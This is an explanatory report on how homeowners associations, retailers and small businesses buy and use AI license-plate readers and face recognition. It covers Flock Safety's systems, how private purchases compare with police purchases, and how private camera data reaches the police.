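# Private Use of AI License-Plate Readers and Face Recognition by Homeowners Associations, Retailers and Small Businesses

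## What are license-plate readers and face recognition, and who is buying them privately?

An automated license-plate reader (ALPR) is a camera with software that turns images of passing vehicles into searchable records of plate, place, time and vehicle features. Face recognition software compares a face in one image with faces in others and scores how alike they are. Police forces use both, and so do a growing number of private organizations. In the United States, private buyers of plate readers include retailers, shopping malls, landlords, hospitals and homeowners associations (HOAs), which manage the shared property of housing developments under elected boards and charge compulsory dues. Some shops, in the United States and elsewhere, run face recognition on the people who walk in.

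Private neighborhoods were early buyers of this technology. Garrett Langley founded Flock Safety, now the largest American supplier, in Atlanta in 2017, after a string of break-ins near his home convinced him that the police lacked the right tools. The company's first customers were HOAs, and police contracts came to dominate its business only later, as Gioino (2026) recounts in *Flock Safety has been a venture darling*.

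### What happens when a car passes

A license-plate reader at a subdivision's exit is a camera mounted on a pole. It usually runs on a solar panel and a cellular connection, which makes it quick to install (Rawlins-Wilson, *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?*, 2026). It photographs every vehicle that passes, whether or not anyone suspects the driver of anything. Software then converts the plate in the picture to text that a computer can sort and compare. The system adds the location, the date and time, and the vehicle's make, model and color. Some systems also capture the driver and passengers, according to *Automatic License Plate Recognition Systems* (2025), a survey of state laws by the Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association.

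Flock's software also records roof racks, bumper stickers, decals, dents, and plates that are missing or covered. The company has called the result a "vehicle fingerprint", and it can make a car findable even when the camera gets no usable plate.

The record then goes to the vendor's servers, where software compares the plate with one or more hot lists, which are lists of plates that trigger an alert when a camera reads them. Police hot lists include stolen cars and vehicles linked to missing people, and a match can alert an officer within moments. The plate is stored even if it matches nothing.

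Accounts differ on whether private owners can make their own hot lists. In 2023, The Intercept's *License Plate Surveillance, Courtesy of Your Homeowners Association* noted that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had reported that they could, and that some HOAs boasted of it. Flock replied that private owners had no direct access to the function. That answer is now out of date, at least for businesses. In *Flock Launches First-Ever Business Network to Strengthen Private Sector Security Collaboration* (2025), Flock Safety tells retailers that their investigators can add a vehicle to a Flock hot list, and that every subscriber to that list will get an alert when a Flock camera next detects it.

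Flock's standard retention period, the time before a record is deleted, was 30 days until August 2026, when Langley (2026) announced a seven-day default in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*. The new default does not apply to private-sector customers, according to Flock Safety's *What Flock’s Privacy and Security Updates Mean for Private Sector Customers*. A store may well keep records of a driver's movements for longer than the local police department does, although police customers can also choose a longer period.

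During that time an authorized user can search the stored records by plate or by description. Flock sells a plain-language search that accepts phrases such as "red pickup truck with a dog in the bed". In Flock Safety's *Boosting HOA Security with License Plate Reader Cameras* (2022), a police lieutenant in Lynn Haven, Florida, describes how officers search by description. When a doorbell camera shows a red pickup cruising a street where someone broke into cars overnight, officers search for red pickups and get plate numbers.

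### Why the stored history matters

A license-plate camera records every plate that passes, and its records can be searched. A guard with a clipboard could, in principle, write down the same plates, but the guard sees one gate, notes only what seems important, and leaves a notebook that someone would have to read line by line. In December 2020, two neighborhoods in northwest Harris County, Texas, put up six cameras between them. The cameras logged 35,000 plates within about a week, and designated board members could look up every car that had left, according to Click2Houston's *About 100 Houston area neighborhoods using license plate readers* (2020).

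Because the cameras record every passing car, a board member or an officer can pick a car today and look up where it was three weeks ago. Repeated sightings also show when a household leaves for work, how often a particular visitor stays overnight, or which house is empty this week. *HOA Surveillance Cameras May Raise New Questions for Home Buyers*, published in 2026 by GAAR, a New Mexico Realtors' association, quotes a Phoenix real estate agent whose clients ask whether a "rogue HOA president" could track when a contractor comes and goes, or when a teenager gets home.

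Linked cameras can show where a car travels as well as when it passes. In a broadcast that BTPM (2026) carried, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, compared this to having a GPS device on the car. He said that if a driver passes 12 Flock cameras on the way to work, "they can map your entire route". That is true only if someone can search the data from all 12. An HOA's own records show traffic at its gates, but the full route becomes visible when camera owners let others, usually the police, search their data.

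Flock's Safe List offers residents a partial way to opt out by letting an HOA mark their plates for different treatment. Around 2019, Langley told Ramsey, in *Installing License Plate Readers in HOAs*, an article for the HOA trade association, that boards either did not extend the option or found few takers. Boards have a reason to hesitate, since a resident on the list might be the thief. The list is for residents, so it does not help visitors, cleaners or delivery drivers. The town's other Flock cameras also still record residents who opt out at home.

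### Face recognition in brief

Face recognition software converts an image of a face into a set of numbers and scores how closely that set resembles another. A one-to-one check, such as unlocking a phone, compares a person's face with a single stored image to confirm that they are who they claim to be. A shop with a watchlist compares the face of each person who enters with many stored faces, typically of people whom staff suspect of earlier thefts. The people entering have not claimed an identity and may not know that their faces are being compared.

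The distinction matters for errors as well as privacy, because each face added to a watchlist creates another chance of a false match. It also separates shop face recognition from most plate reading. A face identifies a person wherever they go, while a plate identifies a car, which several people may drive. Flock says its software for HOAs does not analyze facial features, but Ramsey noted that plate-reader images may show a car's occupants, depending on the angle.

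### The buyers and what they want

HOAs mostly want evidence about property crime. The City of Lake Forest, California, says on its public-safety page, *Safe Lake Forest*, that HOAs use these systems to investigate mail theft, vehicle break-ins, property damage and car accidents. Flock Safety's sales page, *Flock for HOAs*, adds home burglary, parcel theft and illegal dumping. Ramsey attributes the demand to a fear that police treat such crimes as low priorities, but points out that the crimes fell 7.2% in the first half of 2018 compared with a year earlier. Some boards are also replacing security measures that disappointed them. A resident of the Forest Hills neighborhood in Tulsa, Oklahoma, whom Flock quotes in its marketing, calculated that the neighborhood had paid $100,000 over eight years for a drive-through security patrol that never caught anyone.

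Both small and large homeowners associations use license-plate readers. Flock describes a community of 12 homes in McLean, Virginia, with three cameras, and Langley told Ramsey of a Texas association with 55. Two associations that made local news in August 2026 may be more typical. ABC13 Houston's *'It's an invasion of privacy'* (2026) reports that one put cameras at the three entrances of Indigo Lake Estates in Magnolia, Texas. ABC7 San Francisco's *Neighbors raise privacy concerns after Brentwood HOA installs Flock cameras* (2026) reports that the other installed four at the Shadow Lake development in Brentwood, California. Residents in both places complained that they had little say or little notice, which the Brentwood association disputes.

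Another motive, less related to solving crimes, is to attract home buyers. In parts of Florida and Arizona, real estate agents present plate readers as an amenity of gated and golf communities, like the gate itself. Owners who leave for the summer like them, but some younger buyers rule out a subdivision because of them.

Flock has told residents of informal communities without an HOA that they could form a company or partnership to pay for a system and run it. It said this in webinar answers from June 2025, which a forum user reposted (fruser1 (2026), in *Flock Safety HOA Webinar*).

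Landlords also worry about break-ins, and they have parking lots to police. In Flock's early days, AJC's *Meet the new neighborhood watch* reported that apartment complexes were among the company's first hundred or so customers.

Retailers face a different problem, repeat theft. A crew that steals from one store may drive to another branch or a rival chain where nobody knows them, but their license plate links the visits. Flock sells businesses a feature that alerts them when separate investigations involve the same vehicle, and Flock Safety (2025) described another that flags vehicles with no visible plate. Companies that join its Business Network can agree to investigate jointly. Malls have an interest in this because one parking lot serves many stores. Flock also sells to hospitals, logistics firms and hotels.

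Small shops have the same problem as larger retailers but no security department to handle it. A business improvement district, which collects a levy from property owners in a commercial area, can spread the cost of cameras across a whole street. A shop acting alone is more likely to start with the cameras it already has.

Lenders and insurers generally buy plate records rather than operate the cameras themselves. Motorola Solutions' Digital Recognition Network unit arranges for tow trucks and other fleet vehicles to carry plate readers. Stanley (2026) reports in *Beware of Other License Plate Surveillance Companies Besides Flock*, an ACLU analysis, that the unit claims to collect 500 million reads a month and has no apparent limit on how long it keeps them. Customers use the data to find cars for repossession and to assess risk.

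### The sellers

Flock told Gioino that it had passed $500 million in annual recurring revenue in the first half of 2026, at a valuation of $8.3 billion. Its customers lease the cameras, and the 2020 Houston report put the price at $2,000 per camera per year. The San Francisco Chronicle's *Snap the local HOA just captured your license plate number*, an older article, gives $2,500, including installation, upkeep and warning signs. Either price is a small part of the budget for a development of a few hundred homes.

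Motorola Solutions, which owns the older plate-reader firm Vigilant, is Flock's main rival in license-plate data. Axon, the maker of Tasers and police body cameras, began selling plate readers in 2021 and markets them mainly to police. NPR's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* also names Verkada as a competitor. Stanley cites a federal roundup that lists 16 providers and an analyst who counts 46.

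The Maryland company Rekor sells OpenALPR, software that lets existing security cameras read plates. Around 2019 a Rekor executive quoted Ramsey about $45 a month for each converted camera, or $540 a year, roughly a quarter of what Flock was charging. A buyer whose camera already points the right way needs no new pole or device. Face recognition for shops can similarly be software that uses footage from an entrance camera, and it comes largely from other suppliers, including the British company Facewatch.

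### How many private systems are there?

There is no reliable national count of privately owned plate readers. Flock and its competitors do not publish their cameras' locations, and HOAs, as private bodies, do not have to answer public-records requests. The only available figures are company claims and a few outside counts. The outside counts come from volunteers who log cameras they have seen, and from Flock device records that a security researcher, Joshua Michael, says he downloaded in December 2025 using an access token that required no login. Mazurov's *Flock Wants the Most Detailed Map of Its Surveillance Cameras Taken Offline* (2026), published in The Intercept, reports on Michael's map. *Flock’s Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026), from DeFlock The USA, an advocacy site opposed to the cameras, examines the underlying file.

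| Figure | What it covers | Date | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 6,000 | "Communities", with no definition | Undated page, in use in 2026 | Vendor claim: Flock Safety |
| More than 1,000 | Businesses, including 4 of the 10 largest retailers and 7 of the 10 largest malls | October 2025 | Vendor claim: Flock Safety |
| More than 120,000 | Flock cameras, all owners | Summer 2026 | Vendor claim, via Mazurov |
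| 123,638 | Flock plate readers in service, all owners | December 2025 | Outside count of Flock's records: DeFlock The USA |
| 142,848 | Active plate readers of every brand, all owners | September 2026 | Volunteer map: DeFlock The USA |

The camera totals are fairly reliable. Michael's map shows more than 170,000 Flock cameras, which is more than the company claims, but DeFlock The USA found that the file includes tens of thousands of cameras that Flock had only planned or had already taken down. The number in service was close to the company's claim, though the match is approximate because the two figures are some months apart. The finding is more credible because it came from an opponent of Flock, who had no motive to support the company's figure. The volunteers, working from the street, had independently logged 115,062 Flock cameras.

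However, volunteers can log only the plate readers they recognize. A Flock camera on its pole with a solar panel is easy to spot, but an ordinary security camera running plate-reading software looks like any other security camera. The maps therefore probably miss nearly all of the cheapest private systems.

The customer figures are much weaker. A "community" in Flock's usage could be an HOA or a whole city, and the company gives no breakdown. Flock Safety claims more than 12,000 customers of all kinds in an undated release and more than 5,000 police agencies on its sales page. ASIS, a trade body for security professionals, put the number of police agencies at 7,000 in August 2026. Subtracting the police agencies would leave roughly 5,000 to 7,000 other customers, but this is only a rough idea of scale because the dates do not match and the remainder includes schools and perhaps city governments.

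The only independent tally of HOAs is an old one by The Intercept, which found more than 200 that had bought Flock readers by 2023 and called its count the most comprehensive to date. The count must have been well short even then, since Click2Houston had reported about 100 neighborhoods with plate readers around Houston alone in 2020, and Flock now claims more than 50 in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. None of the camera totals separates HOA-leased readers from police-leased ones or covers face recognition.

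## How does a private purchase differ from a police purchase?

An HOA seldom needs a public vote to put up cameras, which is one reason nobody has a good count of HOA cameras. Private and police purchases can be compared directly in Brentwood, California, where the police department bought Flock equipment about a year before the Shadow Lake association did.

In March 2025 the Brentwood police asked the city council for 32 Flock plate readers and three video cameras, costing $240,000 over two years. Council members questioned the police chief and a Flock representative in public about unreasonable searches, immigration enforcement and officers elsewhere who had misused the system. The council then approved the contract 5–0, according to Contra Costa News' *Brentwood Agrees to Add 32 Flock License Plate Reader Cameras* (2025). The Shadow Lake board faced no such hearing before it installed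 its four cameras, though it says it discussed them with homeowners at several open forums.

### How a city buys

A police department spends from a budget that elected officials adopt in public, and a large contract usually needs a separate vote, though that vote can be a formality. Brentwood's staff put the Flock contract on the consent calendar, a list of routine items that a council normally approves together without debate. Councilmember Jovita Mendoza objected that this felt like an attempt to "sneak it into consent". The chief replied that he had seen the purchase as an expansion of an existing program, because the city had used another supplier's plate readers for years.

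Cities must generally invite competing bids for purchases above a certain price, which varies from place to place. Common exceptions may let a city skip bidding if it can show that only one company sells what it wants, or if it joins a contract that another public agency has already negotiated.

Some cities also have a surveillance ordinance, a local law requiring public notice, a use policy and a vote before a city agency acquires surveillance technology. It applies based on the kind of equipment, so it can cover purchases too small for the bidding rules. In Berkeley, California, a civilian Police Accountability Board (PAB) reviews police proposals before the council votes. In its March 2026 recommendations, Berkeley PAB (2026) cited nearby Mountain View, where Flock had switched on a "statewide lookup" setting without telling the police. More than 250 California agencies then ran about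 600,000 unauthorized searches.

Berkeley City Council's *City Council Special Meeting eAgenda May 7, 2026* (2026) listed each proposed Flock purchase separately, with its own term and spending limit. Two more years of plate readers would cost up to $330,000, four years of movable video cameras up to $310,000, and a year of investigative software up to $75,000. A resident could therefore oppose the software without opposing the plate readers.

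Many cities have no such ordinance, and some have no city policy on plate readers at all. In Auburn, California, the police department signed with Flock in 2022, and its own internal policy was the only local rule. For the next four years, the department had about as much freedom in using the readers as an HOA board would. The city council first considered intervening in 2026, after a contentious town hall (Vaz, 2026, *Auburn City Council intervenes in Flock camera debate, considers new regulations*).

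Even a city that bought carelessly has to revisit the decision when the contract expires. Oklahoma City's council renewed its Flock contract in August 2026 over widespread opposition, but imposed oversight measures for the first time (Smothers, 2026, *City Council votes to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras*). Carrollton, Texas, renewed its contract for 82 cameras a month later, also over residents' objections (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *'It's the best tool we have.' Carrollton renews Flock camera contract*). Mountain View's police chief turned the city's cameras off on February 2, 2026, before the contract was up for renewal, and the council voted unanimously to end the contract three weeks later (City of Mountain View, 2026, *City Council Terminates ALPR Contract with Flock Safety*).

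Voters occasionally decide whether police keep their cameras. In November 2026, residents of League City, a Houston suburb, voted 25,436 to 21,673 against keeping the police department's 55 cameras. The ballot question was advisory, but the council had already resolved to remove or cover the cameras within 72 hours of certifying a "no" vote (Percival, *Voters in Texas city rejects Flock cameras*, 2026). In Conroe, north of Houston, the council voted 3–2 against putting the question on the ballot (ABC13 Houston, *Conroe City Council rejects proposal to let citizens decide*, 2026).

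### How an HOA or a shop buys

An HOA board gets its powers from state law and from the association's governing documents, chiefly the bylaws and the deed restrictions that bind every owner. These documents typically let the board look after shared property and sign contracts, but they rarely mention plate readers. Mike Schwab, whose company works to make HOA home sales more transparent, said in GAAR's article that they "are silent" on the technology. He thinks boards should put their surveillance policies to a vote of residents, but few documents would require a vote.

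Advance notice is also largely up to the board. Richard Weaver, a Texas lawyer, told ABC13 Houston that an HOA generally has no duty to tell residents before it installs cameras, unless the deed restrictions require it. But California and Texas require boards to open most meetings to members, so an owner who follows the board closely may hear of a purchase in time to object.

Owners can usually inspect some of the association's records too. In California, they can read its plate-reader privacy policy and vendor contracts but have no right to the images, according to *HOA License Plate Readers*, a guide to the state's HOA law. This keeps owners from looking up when a neighbor comes home. But only owners have the right to inspect the contracts, and most of the drivers at a gate on a given day may not be owners.

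The board also chooses who can search the data. At Paradise Cay in Marin County, California, only two board members had local access, and the system automatically shared its records with the sheriff (The Ark's *Paradise Cay puts in private license-plate cams*).

Owners who dislike the cameras can press the board, replace it at the next election, or try to amend the deed restrictions. Weaver noted that an amendment in Texas takes a 67% vote unless the association's documents set a lower figure. The 67% is of all the votes owners hold, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. In an association of 300 homes with one vote each, opponents would need 201 votes. League City's opponents won with 54% of the ballots cast, which would not have met the 67% threshold.

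A shop's purchase is simpler still. The owner or a manager signs a contract with a vendor, or adds a feature to a contract the business already has. A large chain may ask its lawyers to review the system first, but a small shop may have nobody to ask. Customers who learn of the cameras can complain or shop elsewhere, but they have no board to vote out and, in most places, no right to see the contract. California, however, requires private operators of plate readers to adopt a written policy, and in 2026 an appeals court let a customer sue a parking company that allegedly had none.

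The usual pattern looks like this, though state laws and governing documents vary:

| Step | City police | HOA | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Council, or sometimes the police department alone | Elected board | Owner or manager |
| Competing bids | Required above a set price, with exceptions | Board's choice, unless its documents require them | Company's choice |
| Notice beforehand | Public agenda, and more under a surveillance ordinance | Meetings open to members, often with no duty to announce cameras | Usually none |
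| Use policy | City's or police department's | Board's | Company's |
| Access to purchase records | Generally open to the public on request | Owners | Company only, short of a lawsuit |
| Power to reverse the decision | Council, or voters if the question reaches the ballot | Board, or owners through elections and amendments | Owner or manager |

### What four cameras cost

A small system rarely costs enough that a board must ask its members for approval. Sacra's *Flock Safety*, a profile for investors, lists the company's price as $2,400 per camera per year, plus a one-time installation fee of $350, though Flock tells HOAs that installation is free. Four cameras would cost $9,600 a year, or $32 per home in a community of 300 homes. Installation, if charged, would add less than $5 per home in the first year. At the older price of $2,500 per camera, the annual cost would be about $33 per home.

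A neighborhood with many entrances pays more. Flock Safety's *Homeowners' associations are investing in security cameras to monitor residential streets* (2019) announced 19 cameras for Country Club Vista, a 645-home development in Richmond, California. At $2,400 each, they would now cost about $71 per home.

Public contracts suggest that the real price may be higher than Sacra's figure. Brentwood's contract works out to about $3,430 per device per year. Statesboro, Georgia, agreed in August 2026 to pay almost $1.15 million over five years for 54 cameras and other features, according to the Statesboro Herald's *With council approval, Statesboro Police Dept renews its Flock camera contract*. That is roughly $4,260 per camera per year, including the other features. At that rate, the four-camera association would pay $57 per home a year.

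Even $57 is unlikely to trigger a member vote. In California, a board generally needs members' approval to raise regular dues by more than 20% in a year, or to levy special charges totaling more than 5% of the association's budgeted expenses. A $32 increase would exceed the 20% limit only if dues were below $160 a year. If the 300 homes each paid $100 a month, the association could raise $18,000 through a special charge before reaching the 5% limit.

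A city might not hold a vote on a $9,600 order either. Formal bidding often starts in the tens of thousands of dollars, and many councils let a city manager sign small contracts alone. A police department usually reaches those thresholds because it covers a whole city. Twenty HOAs that each bought four cameras could cover much of the same city, and no single purchase would be large enough to attract attention.

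### Four neighborhoods

In January 2021, the HOA of Rough Hollow, a subdivision in Lakeway, Texas, and the city's police chief, Todd Radford, approved eight Flock cameras, some of them on public streets. Neither the city council nor the homeowners voted on the deal, and The Intercept found that nobody told residents. The mayor, Thomas Kilgore, learned of the cameras only shortly before he announced them at a council meeting that June. By then, they had sent the police more than a dozen alerts.

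Bill Hayes, an executive of the developer that oversaw the HOA, told the council that the system had come to him "sort of with the endorsement of the Lakeway police". He had taken the police chief's support for the city's approval. He said he had not known that the system was not an official city initiative and promised to take the cameras down at once (Community Impact, *Rough Hollow surveillance cameras to be removed from Lakeway city streets*, 2021). The acting police chief said he knew very little about the system and that his department was not involved in collecting the data. Radford resigned "upon request" around that time. Kilgore later said that the chief had exceeded his authority in the Flock deal and had set no formal rules on who could use the data.

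Oakland, California's surveillance ordinance binds city agencies but not homeowner groups. One such group, the Lakeshore Homes Association, wrote its own rules. Its *LPR User Policy* (2024) lets designated agents trained by Flock review images when a resident files a request form about possible illegal activity. The agents must have a valid reason, the system keeps a permanent record of each access, and plate data stays available for 30 days. These limits are sensible, but the association that wrote them also runs the cameras. The ordinance may not keep such systems separate from the city's for long. A coalition letter from ACLU of Northern California (2025) opposed a Flock contract for Oakland's police, partly on the grounds that it would bring in live video from thousands of private cameras.

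The dispute at Shadow Lake was over whether the board had told residents enough. Several residents told ABC7 San Francisco that they had heard nothing until the cameras appeared, and many said they might have supported them if someone had asked. The association answered that it had held open forums between November 2025 and June 2026, sent newsletters before and after installation, and run a survey in which residents named security as a significant concern. It conceded that some owners might not have opened the messages, so both accounts can be true. The survey was not a vote on plate readers, and the association did not claim to have held one.

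The association also said it had been spending about $300,000 a year on round-the-clock patrols and still had thefts. Four cameras at Sacra's price would cost less than 12 days of those patrols. Mendoza, who had voted for the police department's cameras the year before, called the private ones "mass surveillance". The council planned to discuss rules for the private cameras. GAAR later reported that the city was seeking to revoke a permit for an HOA's Flock system, presumably this one, after complaints about private surveillance on public streets.

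The board at Indigo Lake Estates, the Texas development, gave residents a written policy that limits the cameras to public safety and bars using them to enforce association rules or follow anyone's movements. Under the policy, the association will keep images for seven days unless police preserve them for an investigation, and residents can opt out by registering their cars. Joy Herbert, a resident, noticed that the document listed six agencies with access on one page and three on another. A public hearing might have caught that mistake before the cameras went up. When ABC13 Houston covered the dispute, the cameras had been in place for about a day and residents were preparing to take their complaints to the board.

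### How vendors and police promoted private purchases

Police brought the idea for the Rough Hollow cameras to its homeowners association. In December 2020 a Lakeway police sergeant, Jason Brown, wrote to Flock that he was "planting a bug in the ear of the HOA". Two months later, Flock's marketing director told him that the company typically starts with HOAs when it works with police agencies. Brown helped pitch the system at a community event, and Flock invited his chief to a private dinner with other chiefs and customers at an upscale restaurant in Fort Worth. The Intercept obtained emails about the campaign through a public records request to the city.

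Police departments elsewhere also held events to interest HOAs in the cameras, and some cities helped pay for them. Rancho Palos Verdes, California, gave grants to 14 HOAs in 2021, and Saratoga ran a similar program. In return, the associations had to let sheriff's departments review and download their data. Under these terms, a city gets much of what it would get by buying the cameras itself, while the HOA still owns them.

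Flock's pitch to boards emphasizes control and price. In *HOA board members don't buy security cameras without reading this first*, Flock Safety tells boards that they own the footage and decide who sees it, and that "Price is no longer an excuse." Langley also told Ramsey that Flock would follow clients' cases and press police officers to pursue them, saying, "We tend to be pushy." Homeowners who think the police ignore burglaries may value this help as much as the camera.

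Langley said in 2019 that every neighborhood Flock talked to had raised privacy and that none had turned the company down because of it. Defending its work with HOAs, Flock told The Intercept that police can use real evidence, whereas neighbors left to themselves post photos of "allegedly suspicious individuals" on social media.

### Should neighborhoods be free to choose?

Supporters of private choice can argue that residents know their own streets best. A 12-home association in McLean, Virginia, bought three cameras after recording five burglaries in 2019 alone, Flock Safety reports. The residents who wanted the cameras paid for them, and a county police force would be unlikely to give 12 homes three plate readers.

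Another argument is that residents have consented, because people who buy a home in an HOA agree to live under its rules and elect the board that makes the decisions. A private buyer can also act quickly and reverse its decision. An association in Westlake Village, California, planned a year-to-year agreement so that it could drop the cameras if residents tired of them, according to Flock Safety's *Neighborhood keeps eyes open* (2019). By contrast, Statesboro's council committed its city for five years.

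A private purchase isn't necessarily faster than a police purchase. Shadow Lake's board held its forums over about seven months, while Auburn's police signed a contract without a council decision. Local knowledge is a better argument for private purchase than speed, particularly for a gate that only residents and their guests use.

Consent through membership covers only some of the people the cameras record. Owners who bought before anyone proposed cameras agreed to a board with general powers, and they may need a two-thirds vote to take away its power to install cameras. Tenants generally have no vote, because membership comes with ownership. A renter in Brentwood can vote for the city council that approved the police cameras, but not for the board that put a camera at the end of the street. Visitors, home health aides and delivery drivers have no vote either, and some of them have to pass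 the camera for work.

An outsider can usually read a city council's agenda, speak at its meetings and request its records, but an HOA doesn't owe outsiders any of this access. Defenders of HOAs could point out that a city's vote excludes people too. Drivers from neighboring towns had no say in League City's referendum, although the city's cameras recorded them.

The public has more influence over an HOA's cameras when they stand on public streets. Lakeway's council could object to the Rough Hollow cameras partly because some were in the city's right of way, the strip of public land along a road. Brentwood could revoke a permit, and the Westlake Village association needed the city's permission before installing anything. A city has much less power over a camera on private land at the entrance to a gated community.

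A city can also give up this influence. In June 2025 Fort Worth's council granted Flock a 20-year license, with up to two five-year renewals, to put non-police plate readers on public rights of way. HOAs and businesses had asked for it, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Fort Worth approves license-plate-reader cameras at public rights of way* (2025). The council voted on the license as a whole, so an HOA that wants a camera beside a Fort Worth street in 2035 may not need another vote.

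## How does data from private cameras reach the police?

The owner of a private camera decides whether the police can use it. Some owners share a particular image when a detective asks for it, while others give a police department ongoing access as soon as the camera is installed. According to the City of Lake Forest, California, HOAs there usually give the local police access to their systems.

There are five main routes, and they differ mostly in how much the owner has to do each time.

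| Route | Who switches it on | Who can search | What the system logs | Warrant in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footage after a crime | Owner, case by case | Owner, who sends police the result | Owner's search, but not what police do with the copy | None if the owner agrees |
| Standing permission | Owner, for each agency | Officers of that agency | User, time, stated purpose and plate | Usually none |
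| Hot-list alerts | Owner, by connecting the police | Nobody needs to, because software checks every plate | Alerts sent | None |
| Live video | Owner, by joining a police program | Officers watching the feed | Depends on the police department | None if the owner agrees |
| Commercial database | Police, by paying for access | Officers of the paying agency | Depends on the vendor and the agency | Usually none |

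Police generally search Flock's records without a warrant, according to *Home Depot and Lowe's Share Data From Hundreds of AI Cameras* (Koebler, 2025), published by the technology news site 404 Media. The owner of a private camera has usually agreed to the search, which is one reason a court may not require a warrant. Washington State, however, has its own warrant rule.

### Footage after a crime

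Owners keep the most control when they hand over footage case by case. Flock Safety tells residents to report a crime to the police, then look for the car in their neighborhood's footage. They may have to ask the HOA president or whoever manages the cameras. That person can download the images and send them to an officer. The copy is outside Flock's system, so the 30-day deletion no longer applies to it.

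Some police departments keep a list of private cameras so that officers know whom to ask for video. In North Carolina, the Town of Duck's *Flock Safety Home Camera Program* invites residents to register theirs. Registering a camera lets the police know that it exists but does not give them its video.

The police can sometimes get footage even if the camera's owner refuses to share it. They can seek a warrant or a subpoena, and they can also approach the vendor. Under Flock Safety's usage policy, the customer is the sole owner of the data, but Flock can disclose footage to the police when the law requires it, or when Flock believes in good faith that disclosure is reasonably necessary for certain purposes, such as responding to an emergency.

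### Standing permission

An owner can give police standing permission to search the cameras from their own computers, so officers don't have to ask each time. In 2024, police in Waterford, Connecticut, sent the local Lowe's a written request and got continuous access. Police in Berlin, another Connecticut town, said they had used Lowe's and Home Depot cameras across the state. CT Insider, a local news outlet, reported both cases, and the car site Wheelfront repeated its reporting in May 2026.

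Flock's police customers can share their cameras with one other department, every agency within a chosen radius, or the whole state. They can also join National Lookup, which lets police anywhere in the country search participating departments' cameras for a full plate number. *Flock Can Share Driver-Surveillance Data Even When Police Departments Opt Out* (Stanley, 2025) reports that three-quarters of Flock's law-enforcement customers had joined by late 2025.

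Private customers have fewer sharing options. Flock told Koebler that a business cannot choose statewide or national sharing and must arrange sharing with each police agency separately. The company also told Knutsson, a technology columnist for Fox News, that sharing is off until the owner turns it on.

These limits slow wide sharing but don't prevent it. Holly Beilin, a Flock spokesperson, confirmed to CT Insider that nothing in the software stops a company from sharing with any police agency that asks. She said private clients typically share with local police but that "jurisdictions do often cross". A retail chain that approved every request could end up sharing data almost nationwide.

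Flock logs the user's name, the date and time, the purpose of the search, and the plate or description the officer entered. Langley wrote in Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) that each search stays permanently in the audit trail of every agency whose cameras it covered. The purpose is the weak point of these records, because officers have typed entries such as "investigation", "test" and "sus vehicle". According to Rankin and Lauer's *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (2026), by January 1, 2027, Flock will require police users to enter a code that ties each search to a case, and will require police departments to use a tool that locks out officers whose searches look abnormal. Both changes apply to police accounts, so they should also cover an officer's search of a store's cameras.

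Residents can often request a police department's search log, but not a store's records. Ken Barone, who manages a project on racial profiling at the University of Connecticut, called private plate-reader data "entirely a black box".

A business can also help the police buy cameras instead of sharing data from its own. Walmart helped pay for the cameras in Bellmead, Texas, according to The Waco Bridge's *Flock license plate cameras are surging in Texas* (2026). If those cameras belong to the police, they have wider sharing options than a store's own cameras.

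### Hot-list alerts

Alerts reach the police without anyone having to run a search. Flock takes one of its hot lists from the National Crime Information Center, the FBI's main criminal database. Langley said in 2020 that the list held about a quarter of a million vehicles and that Flock had reported just over 67,000 wanted vehicles that January. *Fast-Growing Company Flock is Building a New AI-Driven Mass-Surveillance System* (Stanley, 2022) found that Flock's cameras downloaded a fresh list only twice a day, so a car the police had already recovered could set off alerts for up to 12 hours.

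Accounts differ on whether private owners have to turn these alerts on. Stanley wrote in 2022 that Flock ran all plates against the FBI's list. Flock Safety now tells communities that the alerts begin once they connect their local police to the platform. Flock said in a post quoted by Koebler that a private customer must opt in and sign an agreement with the local police. A Texas sheriff's records from 2025 favor Flock's account, because they list some private cameras with alerts on and others with alerts off. Flock may have changed its practice since 2022.

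Police can also create their own hot lists. They can add a vehicle to one without linking it to any suspected crime, according to Footnote4a, a surveillance watchdog group that The Waco Bridge consulted.

### What private owners can search

Langley has called the police Flock's "actual end-user". He said neighborhoods and malls might pay for a camera, but the police are usually the only ones who look at what it records.

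Owners can view footage, but mainly from their own cameras. The Town of Zionsville, Indiana, tells residents that an HOA's camera administrator can access only the HOA's cameras. Flock says that private customers never get access to police data, and the ACLU does not dispute this in its criticism of the company.

Retailers can also put plates on Flock hot lists. Koebler quoted an anonymous Reddit user who claimed to work in security at Lowe's and described getting phone alerts when a flagged plate entered the parking lot. The ACLU and Flock have disagreed about whether an HOA board can do the same.

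Retailers that join Flock's Business Network can share data with each other, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) has criticized as "unregulated data sharing". They cannot search police cameras.

### The Johnson County records

The best evidence of how widely stores share their camera data is a 173-page document from the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, that names thousands of entities whose Flock cameras the office could search. The office released it in response to a public-records request from EFF, which has been asking police departments for lists of every Flock camera they can search. EFF shared the document with 404 Media, which published Koebler's report on August 6, 2025.

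Koebler counted 173 Lowe's stores on the list, which the Miami Herald later misreported as 173 cameras. The two chains' cameras together numbered in the hundreds. Many of the Lowe's stores were far from Texas, including ones in Danville and Forsyth, Illinois; Terre Haute, Indiana; and Rochester Hills, Michigan.

The sheriff's office could also search cameras at dozens of Home Depot stores, all in Texas. Koebler took this as a sign that Home Depot might share only with agencies in the same state as the store. Hot-list alerts were on for every Home Depot camera on the list and off for every Lowe's camera. Several Home Depot stores had also connected Raven, a Flock system that uses microphones to detect gunshots.

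Lowe's had therefore shared more widely, though Home Depot had shared more kinds of data. The difference suggests that each company made its own choices, as Flock says its customers do. A Texas sheriff has little obvious need for plate data from a parking lot in Michigan, so Lowe's may well have approved access for many agencies at once. If so, Johnson County would be one of many with a similar list.

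The document lists cameras that the office could search. It does not show that a deputy ever searched a Lowe's camera, and it does not include the terms either retailer agreed to.

Lowe's and the sheriff's office did not respond to Koebler. Home Depot said it had "close partnerships with law enforcement" against theft, but declined to discuss specific security measures, saying that would help criminals. Flock said companies' security teams sometimes work with police across a region, but gave no details.

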